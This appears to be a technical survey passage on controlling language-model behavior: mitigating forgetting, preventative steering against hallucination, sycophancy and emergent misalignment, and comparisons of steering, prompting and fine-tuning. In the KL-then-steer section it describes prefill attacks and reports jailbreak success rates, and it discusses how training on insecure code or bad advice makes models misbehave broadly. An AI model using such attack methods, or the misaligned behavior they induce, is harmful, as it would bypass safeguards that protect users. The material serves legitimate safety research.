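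An engineer can reduce forgetting by replaying old data, penalizing KL divergence, averaging the old and new weights, or training for fewer steps. Each method can also weaken the behavior the training was meant to produce.

**Data replay.** InstructGPT's pretraining updates are an example of replay. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, weighting these updates with a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. The reward fell as γ rose, but human ratings hardly changed. PPO raised that model's share of truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 31% to 55%, but with PPO-ptx, which adds the replay, the share was only 30%. In the largest model, PPO-ptx kept most of the gain, with 71% truthful answers compared with 76% for PPO and 28% for GPT-3. Replay also doubled the training time.

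The choice of training data also affects how much a model forgets. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal text with training on Tülu 3, a general instruction and preference dataset. The general data caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning, though it did better on some other measures. Varied training data is therefore no substitute for replaying the kind of text on which the engineer wants to preserve performance.

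**KL penalties.** Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the penalty's coefficient, β, in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without replay. Even 100 times the usual value didn't reverse the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the reward fell sharply. Replay therefore preserved more of both the old capabilities and the new behavior. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why this can happen: the penalty compares the models only on prompts from the new task, so it protects an old task only if its prompts are similar. A penalty measured on old prompts would limit forgetting directly, but it would require the old data, as replay does.

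Other methods penalize or block changes to particular weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty to LoRA that preserved about 4 percentage points of performance on old tasks, but stronger penalties made the model learn less, or learn more slowly. For safety training, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning.

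**Weight averaging.** Taking a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights scales the whole weight change by a number λ between 0 and 1. As with mild steering, the behavior change should grow roughly in proportion to λ, and the increase in loss on old text roughly in proportion to λ², if the original weights were close to the best ones for that text. A λ of 0.5 would then keep about half of the behavior change and a quarter of the damage. The tradeoff is better if the behavior levels off before λ reaches 1. For example, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests at λ = 1 might still refuse 97% at λ = 0.7.

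*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared many remedies for the forgetting caused by behavior training and found averaging particularly effective. Using different values of λ for different layers improved the trade-off further, in models that included OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a slight loss remained. Shrinking LoRA's intruder dimensions is a more selective version of the same idea, but Shuttleworth and colleagues tested it on skills and classification tasks, not on behaviors.

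Stopping training early doesn't weaken the behavior if it has already stopped improving. In one of Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa kept forgetting after its accuracy on the new task had leveled off, so the later steps only did harm. Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of PPO-ptx training in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found no benefit. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2, which had started above GPT-3's, fell slightly below.

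It is hard to know when to stop fine-tuning because the loss on held-out examples can stop improving before the model's behavior does. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for 16 passes through the data. The held-out loss stopped improving after one pass, but people preferred the answers of models trained for longer. The stopping point therefore has to come from measurements of the behavior itself and of the abilities the model should keep.

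## Steering during training versus steering at inference

Fine-tuning can give a model an unwanted trait along with new knowledge. For example, a model that learns unfamiliar facts may also become more likely to make facts up. An engineer can subtract a vector for the trait whenever the fine-tuned model runs, but strong steering at inference damages the text. In preventative steering, the engineer instead adds the vector during training and removes it when training ends.

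### How preventative steering works

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), an Anthropic paper. A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait such as sycophancy. The procedure needs only a description of the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to collect the answers for "evil". The model answers the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, and a judge model discards answers that don't show the intended behavior.

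The engineer then fine-tunes the weights θ with the vector v added to the activation h:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x;\; h \rightarrow h + \alpha v)$$

This loss is nearly the same as ReFT-r1's, except that the vector is fixed and the weights are trained. Because the vector already steers the model toward the trait, the model assigns higher probability to training examples that show the trait, so the loss pushes the weights less in that direction.

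Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation's position along v starts at 1 and the training data fit best at 3. Ordinary fine-tuning also moves the activations for a chemistry question a little, to 1.5:

| | Text like the training data | Chemistry question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then subtracting 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
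| Preventative steering at strength 2, vector removed | 1 | 1 |

Both methods remove the trait from text like the training data, but subtraction pushes the chemistry question to a position the model never had, while preventative steering leaves it where it was. The strength of preventative steering has to be about right. At a strength of 3, training would push the weights down to 0 to compensate, and removing the vector would leave the model with less of the trait than it had at the start.

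### Learning new facts without more hallucination

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two kinds of steering at the same level of hallucination. They generated 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and turned each into 20 question-and-answer conversations. To the model, a true fact it has never seen resembles an invented one, so training on these facts may also teach it to state things it doesn't know.

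Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on reworded questions about the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but increased hallucination. Applied at every layer, inference steering brought hallucination back to its original score of about 20 out of 100 at a coefficient of 2.0, which left 37% accuracy on the new facts. Preventative steering did the same at a coefficient of 1.25, which left 79% accuracy. Inference steering also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, while preventative steering preserved it.

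At equal hallucination, inference steering lost 56 points and preventative steering lost 14. Setting the inference coefficient to 0 restores the fine-tuned model and its 93%, so the model hasn't forgotten the facts. A vector that opposes hallucination may make the model less likely to state what it has just learned. Preventative steering has no coefficient to reset afterward, so recovering its 14 points would take more training. The experiment subtracted a constant vector at every token, and a gate that steered fewer tokens might have kept more of the facts.

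Chen and Arditi next tried preventative steering on data that doesn't encourage the trait, such as correct medical answers and the model's own answers. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from above zero in the original model to about zero. This is the result expected from the invented example when the vector has a stronger effect than the data.

In a preliminary test on the correct medical answers, MMLU accuracy was 72.4% before training, 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 72.3% after fine-tuning with the evil vector at a coefficient of 3.0. Both trained models made medical mistakes at a rate of 4%, down from 12% before training. The steering seems to have prevented some forgetting without slowing learning. But correct medical answers contain no evil for the vector to account for, so the mechanism above doesn't explain why it would protect general knowledge,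 and the result needs repeating.

### What else the vector blocks

An intervention that stops a model from learning anything also stops it from learning unwanted behavior. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a learning rate of zero would perfectly prevent the unwanted learning. A fair test therefore has to measure how well the model learned the intended behavior as well as how much unwanted behavior it avoided.

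Kaczér and colleagues tested steering during training against emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful answers in one narrow field makes a model misbehave in others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. Adding the evil vector at a strength of 5 reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 97% on average. It also made general answers more coherent. After training on bad legal advice, 5.7% of general answers were incoherent, compared with 22.7% without the vector.

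However, the vector also kept the model from learning part of what was in the training data. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.7% to 3.9% for legal questions and from 51.7% to 29.7% for medical questions. This suggests that preventative steering could also block a useful skill that resembles the unwanted trait, such as writing a convincing villain.

On harmless tasks, the vector's effect depended on the kind of training. When the model learned from examples to answer questions in Faroese, it scored 48.8% with the vector and 41.6% without it. On grade-school mathematics, ordinary reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 66.3% to 90.7%. Reinforcement learning with the evil vector brought it to only 66.0% at a strength of 1 and lowered it to 38.3% at a strength of 5.

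A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so the steered model has to produce a correct answer before training can reward it. The model is also trained while the vector shifts its activations, and that shift disappears when the engineer removes the vector.

Preventative steering can also change behavior that accuracy and coherence scores don't measure. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination. They added the matching vector at one layer, at strengths up to 3. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and they report that MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep.

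The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a strength of 3, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination was still at 77.3%. Part of this reduction probably reversed an effect of the hallucination data, which had made all three models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects, and in Llama 3.1 8B it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%.

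Tang and colleagues found that hallucination stayed above 96% in every model at steering strengths up to 1.25, the strength that restored the original level in the new-facts experiment. They steered one layer instead of all layers, and their data encouraged hallucination directly. The flat coherence scores therefore come partly from weak suppression. They couldn't compare preventative and inference steering at the same trait level, because they applied inference steering to the original models, which showed the traits much less than the fine-tuned ones. Each result comes from a single run.

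### Using a prompt or an adapter instead of a vector

An engineer can also supply the unwanted trait through a prompt. In inoculation prompting, the training examples begin with an instruction to show the trait, and the engineer removes that instruction after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish," the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. Wichers and colleagues (2025), who developed the technique independently, report that it reduced sycophancy and toxicity while limiting disruption to learned capabilities.

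In the mathematics experiment by Kaczér and colleagues, reinforcement learning with an evil system prompt avoided the failure and reached 91.0% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. But the prompt was much less effective than the vector against emergent misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model. After training on legal advice using the prompt, 16.5% of general answers were still misaligned, compared with 1.0% using the vector.

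A prompt also can't supply a trait that the model refuses to show or can't perform. Riché and colleagues avoid this problem with inoculation adapters, which are LoRAs that they train on the unwanted trait, freeze during the main training, and discard afterward. Across nine setups, the adapters formed the best observed frontier between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering or inoculation prompting, the best of the older methods. The confidence intervals are too wide to establish how large the adapters' advantage is.

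### Training a model to tolerate steering

KL-then-steer keeps the vector at inference and trains the model to cope with it. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x;\, v)\,\big\|\,p_{0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_0$ is the original model without steering and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x;\, v)$ is the trained model with vector v added. At each step they build a vector from sentences about a bad concept, such as crime, and a harmless one, such as tennis. They multiply it by a random positive or negative strength and train a LoRA so that the steered answers match the original model's. Some steps use no vector, which preserves the model's unsteered behavior.

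Taken literally, this loss would train away every effect of steering, including the useful ones. But the training prompts are almost all harmless questions, and the vectors still work on jailbreaks, which look quite different. The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat with a vector against harmful answers. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it:

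| Model | Steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| LoRA trained on preferences | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Cautious system prompt | 0 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |

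At a steering strength of −0.75, the original and trained models had identical attack rates, so their MT-Bench scores are comparable. Steering lowered the original model's score by 1.86 points. The trained model scored 0.50 points higher than the original under the same steering, so training recovered about a quarter of the loss.

The LoRA in the table was trained on pairs of good and bad answers, half of them from the same harmlessness data used to make the steering vector. It stopped more jailbreaks than KL-then-steer at −0.75 and scored 1.26 points higher on MT-Bench. Prefill attacks succeeded 4 percentage points more often against it, but that is a difference of only two of the 50 requests tested. If a developer already knows which behavior to target and has time to train, ordinary preference training looks better here. Stickland and colleagues recommend steering as an addition to fine-tuning,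 not a replacement for it. Their abstract says combining the two prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but in their results table the jailbreak rate falls from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of a third.

Another alternative is to use a separate classifier as a gate, so that the model is steered only when a request looks unsafe. In a test of this approach, Llama Guard 2 classified every MT-Bench question as safe, so steering didn't affect those answers. With this gate, the original model did about as well as the KL-then-steer model without one.

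### Writing steering into the weights

An engineer who doesn't want to run steering code at inference can build some kinds of steering into the weights. For a direction d of length 1, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, change each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

This edit amplifies the component of W's output along d, so unlike a constant vector, it adds nothing where that component is zero. It was used to make five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters give shorter answers. Amplifying every layer equally produced degenerate text, so a separate strength was tuned for each layer to shorten answers while keeping KL divergence low. Answers to requests for a brief summary fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens on average.

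They then fully fine-tuned the edited models on general instruction data. On average, 73% of the shortening survived, but the models varied widely. Llama 3 8B's answers became even shorter, while SOLAR-10.7B's returned to their original length. Training reversed almost none of the weight edit in any model, so SOLAR's long answers must have returned for another reason. Checking the edited weights won't reveal such a change, so a developer has to measure the behavior again after any further training.

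*VSPO* (2026) pursues the same goal less directly. It steers the model during reinforcement learning to vary its behavior, so that training can make the desired variation persist without the steering vector.

### Building the control in during pretraining

Conditional pretraining gives the model a control signal from the start, so steering doesn't depend on pushing activations into unfamiliar states. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to build Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They split documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens and used a sparse autoencoder to record which of 844 concepts each segment contained. A separate encoder read some of the concepts that were present and some that were absent, and the main model used the encoder's output to predict the segment's text.

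The researchers also joined unrelated segments at 15% of the boundaries. At those boundaries, the preceding text was of little use for predicting the next segment, so the model had to rely on the concepts. At inference, the model predicts the concepts for its next segment, and an engineer can blend in other concepts.

They tested it with AxBench's 0-to-2 grades on 100 concepts. Quality in this table is the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction relevance:

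| Model and method | Strength | Concept score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, conditioning | 0 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| | 3 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| | 5 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| | 6 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B, difference of means | 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 |
| | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| | 1 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, difference of means | 0 | 0.29 | 1.77 |
| | 1 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The strengths use different units, so it is more useful to compare rows with similar concept scores. At a concept score of about 1, conditioning lowered Mancelle's quality by 0.10 from its unsteered level, while a difference-of-means vector lowered Qwen's by 0.85 and Pythia's by 1.35, which left Pythia's text almost unusable. Conditioning had little effect below a strength of 3 and was still improving at 6, the strongest setting tested, so the sweep doesn't show where its quality collapses.

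The advantage over other methods is much smaller. A LoRA trained for each concept gave Qwen a concept score of 1.03 and lowered quality by 0.09, about the same trade-off as conditioning. Castillo and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia on Mancelle's steered conversations, with an instruction naming the concept in each prompt. Prompting that model produced a concept score of 1.61 and a quality score of 1.35, both better than Mancelle's best setting. The researchers say the comparison favors prompting because the instructions had the same form in training and testing. Conditioning was harder to undo with adversarial prompts, and some developers may care more about that resistance than about quality.

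The grades are also approximate. Three human annotators checked 150 samples, and their fluency grades matched the judge model's only 42% of the time.

Conditional pretraining may also reduce capability before any steering is applied. Mancelle scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower benchmark scores to repeating the training data nearly ten times. Mancelle was trained on 54 billion distinct tokens, while Pythia was trained on 300 billion and Qwen on more than 10 trillion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the data. In a smaller experiment, a 400-million-parameter version and a conventional model were trained on the same data with the same recipe, and the conditioned model still had a better trade-off between control and quality.

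### Knowing the trait in advance

Preventative steering requires the developer to name the unwanted trait before training. With inference steering, the developer can address a problem that users discover after release and adjust the steering strength without retraining. Changing the strength of preventative steering requires another fine-tuning run. Computing the vector takes less compute than that run, at under one GPU-hour for the models that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

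KL-then-steer requires less foresight about which behaviours will need steering, because one round of training covers vectors for many concepts. Stickland and colleagues took the model they had tested on jailbreaks and steered it against sycophancy without retraining it. The steered model chose the user's suggested answer 45% less often, and its accuracy improved.

Conditional pretraining requires the developer to settle the list of concepts before pretraining begins. A broad list makes later surprises less likely, but labeling the text takes a lot of compute. Labeling took 5% to 10% of the compute budget for Mancelle's small, repeated dataset, and Castillo and colleagues estimate that labeling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much compute as the pretraining itself.

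## Steering, prompting and fine-tuning measured side by side

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues tested prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same task, AxBench, in which a model answers an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, which might be the Golden Gate Bridge. The 500 concepts came from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing it. The researchers used these responses for full fine-tuning and LoRA. Several steering methods used them too, along with 72 ordinary responses for contrast. For prompting, the researchers had a language model write an instruction for each concept and put it before the user's request.

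The controlled models answered ten AlpacaEval instructions per concept, in at most 128 tokens. These are the overall scores, out of 2, on the task built for layer 20 of each model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |

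Full fine-tuning was expensive, so its score covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model.

Prompting scored highest on both models, but its lead over steering depends on whether LoReFT counts as steering. LoReFT trains a low-rank edit to the activations without changing the weights. Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues group it with steering. If it counts as steering, the best steering method almost tied with prompting on the 2B model. Even then, it trailed by 0.3 on the 9B model, because prompting's score rose by almost half with model size and LoReFT's barely changed. Larger models are generally better at following instructions, which probably explains most of the rise in prompting's score.

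The overall score mixes behavior change with cost, so this ranking doesn't show which method did the most damage.

### Eleven side effects instead of two

Yang and colleagues used AxBench's concepts and grading again for SteerScope in October 2026, but measured costs separately. They compared 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B: 19 kinds of steering, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Their eleven side effects are:

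- the relevance and fluency of AlpacaEval answers;
- accuracy on MMLU, MATH, TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tasks);
- instruction following on IFEval;
- two measures of social bias;
- how often harmful requests succeed, and how often the model refuses harmless ones.

On both models, any steering method that changed behavior more than a prompt written for the concept also caused a larger average loss of capability and fluency. The same was true in over 99.8% of draws when the eleven measures were weighted at random, with all weightings equally likely.

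Trained interventions generally had better trade-offs than directions computed from activations without training. On the 2B model, weak steering with some vectors slightly raised MMLU accuracy, but reversing those vectors eliminated the gain or lowered accuracy. Any gain therefore depends on the concept being steered, since a small disturbance alone doesn't help.

The average cost is useful for an overall verdict, but the separate grades show what each method gives up. The next table has results for the 9B model on 20 English instructions for each of 50 concepts, or 15 concepts for full fine-tuning. The generated prompt is the one that a language model wrote for each concept, and the fixed prompt uses the same sentence every time with the concept filled in. A-PSR is the version of PSR that steers every layer. All changes are on a 0-to-2 scale, relative to the uncontrolled model:

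| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |
| A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| LoRA | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.207 |
| Difference of means | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

The generated prompt dominates LoRA and difference of means on these three measures. It also did better than full fine-tuning on all three, though the two were tested on different numbers of concepts. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the generated prompt but lost more relevance and fluency, so neither dominates the other.

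Small differences in the table may mean little. When Wu and colleagues had five people grade 30 answers each, the judge model's grades correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as well as one person's grades correlated with another's. The judge is therefore no worse than a human grader, but human graders disagree a good deal. The fixed prompt's apparent improvement in fluency is probably too small to interpret.

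#### Where A-PSR's extra cost comes from

A-PSR raised AxBench's overall score by 1.18 in this test, compared with 1.03 for the generated prompt. But the prompt does better when eleven side effects are averaged, because a rough calculation puts most of A-PSR's harm outside relevance and fluency. At its chosen strength on the 9B model, A-PSR worsened the eleven measures by an average of 0.12 on scales from 0 to 1, or about 1.32 in total. Relevance and fluency are scored from 0 to 2, so their losses in the table are halved and contribute only 0.099 and 0.052 to that total. That leaves about 1.17 for the other nine measures, an average of 0.13 each.

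This is approximate, because the average drop covers more concepts than the table does. But most of A-PSR's drop is evidently in capabilities and safety, which AxBench's three grades don't cover. A developer who chose A-PSR for its AxBench score could unexpectedly lose about 13 points on a typical benchmark.

The choice of benchmarks may also favor prompting. Five of the eleven measures use only the probabilities the model assigns to given answers. A prompt that asks the model to bring up gardening can't add gardening to a multiple-choice answer, while a steering vector still changes the activations from which the model picks a letter. The prompt might do more harm if the model had to explain its answer and include gardening in the explanation. The MATH test requires written solutions, but only to problems from the easiest of the benchmark's five levels.

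#### The choice of prompt changes the verdict

A-PSR nearly matches the fixed prompt's concept gain and loses less than half as much relevance, but it loses some fluency, while the fixed prompt loses none. If Yang and colleagues had tested only the fixed prompt, steering would have looked much better.

We can make a closer comparison by imagining a developer who uses the fixed prompt for 88% of requests and the generated prompt for the rest. The average concept gain would be 1.410, the same as A-PSR's:

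| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the two prompts | 1.410 | 0.459 | −0.018 |
| A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |

A-PSR is the better choice at this level for someone who cares only about relevance and fluency, and equally about both. However, better prompts than these two could be written, and one between them in forcefulness might keep more relevance than the mixture does.

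Much of the relevance lost with the fixed prompt can be explained by its wording. The prompt includes an instruction to use the concept "even if it is not related to the question", so a model that goes off topic is partly following instructions. The training data have a similar problem, because the example responses were written under instructions to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Models trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning learn to imitate those responses, so some of their lost relevance may come from the examples and not from forgetting. Cleaner examples might reduce this loss for both methods.

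The two prompts also ranked differently on the smaller model, where the generated prompt was better on all three measures. Its concept gain was 0.957 and its relevance loss was 0.111, compared with 0.765 and 0.304 for the fixed prompt. LoRA also did better on the smaller model. Its concept gain was 1.078, higher than either prompt's, with a relevance loss of 0.304 and a fluency loss of 0.028.

LoRA's lower concept gain on the 9B model may reflect its training settings. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0009 on the 2B model and 0.005 on the 9B model. When they cut the training data from 144 examples per concept to 24, LoRA raised the 9B model's overall score by 0.09, compared with 0.91 for A-PSR. On the 2B model, LoRA raised the score by 0.39 with 24 examples.

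#### Other languages

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, without changing the strengths they had chosen in English. Most methods still expressed the concept about as strongly, but their answers usually drifted further from the request. This is the relevance lost on the 9B model:

| Method | English | Average of the other four languages |
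|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 0.038 | 0.079 |
| A-PSR | 0.198 | 0.270 |
| LoRA | 0.187 | 0.510 |
| Difference of means | 0.379 | 0.666 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.527 | 0.522 |

A-PSR and LoRA lost almost the same amount of relevance in English, but LoRA lost nearly twice as much as A-PSR in the other languages. An engineer who tests only in English could therefore choose a method that works much worse for users of other languages.

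### Removing a behavior instead of adding one

AxBench and SteerScope ask a model to add something to its answers. In June 2026, Macocco and colleagues also tested removal, and the ranking of the methods reversed. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3-3B, each in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version. They compared prompts and a small LoRA of rank 2 with three kinds of steering:

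- Contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-means method from Panickssery and colleagues.
- Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds a direction taken from a classifier that separates text with the target property from text without it.
- Linear AcT, which trains a linear map that moves activations from one kind of text toward the other.

In the injection task, the model received a generic request such as "Tell a story" and had to include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, in its response. Prompting and LoRA produced more fluent text than steering, with a stronger presence of the concept. Steering could inject concepts into the base models' responses, but it made them much less fluent and relevant, partly because the text became repetitive. It had little effect on the instruction-tuned models, whose responses mostly left the concept out.

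Instruction-tuned models can still respond to steering. In SteerScope, whose models are also instruction-tuned, A-PSR raised concept grades by well over a point, and even the simple difference-of-means vector raised the 9B model's grade by 0.457. The two studies used different models, layers and strengths, any of which could explain the different results. Macocco and colleagues recommend a sweep of settings for ITI and Linear AcT, so a stronger setting might have changed the instruction-tuned models more but made their output less fluent.

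In the removal task, the model received prompts designed to provoke toxic text. All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or LoRA did, often by a wide margin, though the effect was smaller in the instruction-tuned models. Steering may have worked better than prompting because a steering vector pushes the model in the same direction regardless of the request, while a request for abusive text can counteract an instruction to be nice in the same text.

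However, the judge graded only toxicity, not coherence, so a model that repeated a harmless word would get the best possible score. The fluency grades are averages over the 60 concepts in the injection task, so they don't measure fluency on the toxicity task. We can't tell how much steering reduced text quality while lowering toxicity, at least in the base models, where it did damage fluency on the injection task.

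The prompts were also fairly basic. One told the model it is positive and always nice, and Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts could do better. Prompting isn't always worse at removal. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, a system prompt reduced successful multi-turn jailbreaks slightly more than clamping a refusal feature did, and it lowered MMLU accuracy much less.

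### Steering and prompting on summaries

Changing the tone of a text doesn't require the model to leave the topic, so it should reduce relevance less than adding an unrelated concept does. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested this kind of control on summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers, using difference-of-means vectors and prompts to change topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The comparison did not include fine-tuning.

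In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, these were the average sentiment scores of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Setting | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 |
| Prompt for positive sentiment | 0.27 |
| Steering at strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 0.79 |

Steering at strength 1 changed sentiment almost as much as the prompt, and strength 2 changed it far more. Prompting improved faster than steering as model size increased, and the two methods gave about equal control in larger models.

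Prompts had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries. The effect of steering depended on its strength and on the property being steered. For sentiment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, overlap with human-written reference summaries was stable at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell outside that range. Steering may therefore do little harm on this task at the level of control that a prompt can reach, though small models deteriorate at lower strengths than large ones. Steering toward toxicity substantially damaged the summaries at any strength above 1.

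Strongly steered models made things up before their text became repetitive. Models steered toward positive sentiment sometimes invented happy events that weren't in the article, and models steered toward negative sentiment invented bad ones. Readability vectors caused less of this. The invented sentences can be perfectly fluent, so finding them requires comparing the summary with the article, not just grading its fluency. A summary with false facts is arguably worse than a clumsy one because the reader has no sign that anything is wrong.

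Braun and colleagues got the best trade-off between control and quality by combining steering with prompting. In Gemma 3 12B, moving sentiment by half a point took a strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. If damage grows with the square of strength, that reduction cuts the damage to a ninth. But at strengths above 1, adding a prompt to topic steering made the summaries worse than steering alone did. A developer who adds a prompt therefore has to reduce the steering strength to avoid increasing the damage along with the control.

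Sprejer and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they added a prompt to Auto Steer in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Emotion steering at equal success

The clearest comparison of all three methods is in Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. They made Llama 3.1 8B express emotions such as anger, joy and fear using prompts, steering vectors and LoRA, with many settings of each. GPT-4o identified the emotion in the model's open-ended answers and graded the text from 1 to 5. Three of the settings in the table happen to express the target emotion about equally often:

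| Method | Answers with the target emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with an instruction | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| LoRA | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Difference of means at two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Classifier direction at every layer | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

At about 74% success, the prompt lowered coherence by 0.1, LoRA by 0.4 and the steering vector by 0.9. Fluency losses followed the same order. Adding examples to the prompt raised success to 87.3%, and the text was still better than the steered text, which had a success rate of 74.6%. Steering every layer had a higher success rate than any prompt in the table, but left the text barely usable.

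The match holds only for open-ended answers. When the model had to choose its current emotion from a list, it picked the target emotion 100% of the time with the prompt, 98.6% with the two-layer vector and 46.7% with LoRA. On that measure, LoRA changed the model much less than the other two methods did, so its good text quality comes partly from weaker control.

Prompts also gave little control over intensity. Asking for a stronger emotion in the instruction-only prompt raised success from 74.6% to 77.5%. Increasing the strength of a steering vector steadily increased emotional expression but quickly reduced quality. Training LoRA for more steps gradually strengthened the emotion and kept the text fluent. An engineer who needs adjustable intensity might therefore prefer LoRA to a vector, if it's practical to store several trained versions.

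Banayeeanzade and colleagues report the same general trends in Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, and human graders ranked the methods in a similar order. Steering did better on personality. For extraversion, the researchers set each method to the widest range it could cover without losing text quality. A steering vector applied to only a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on two of three measures, one based on answers to everyday situations and one on writing style. Prompting did better across the five traits overall.

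Some side effects came from the emotion itself. A joyful model was easier to jailbreak whether it was prompted or steered, so switching to a gentler method wouldn't remove this kind of side effect. It also means that a developer who compares a steered joyful model with a neutral one can't attribute the whole loss of safety to steering.

### How far the results generalize

Prompting has the best record for preserving text quality in these studies, both for changing tone and for inserting unrelated concepts. The tone results matter because few users want unrelated concepts inserted, and a model can hardly mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a tax answer without losing some relevance. The summarization and emotion studies remove most of this conflict, and prompts still did little damage. There is less evidence on honesty, caution and other behaviors that affect what a model concludes. None of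 the five main studies in this section focused on these behaviors, so the evidence comes from narrower tests, such as the comparison of a system prompt with a refusal feature by O'Brien and colleagues.

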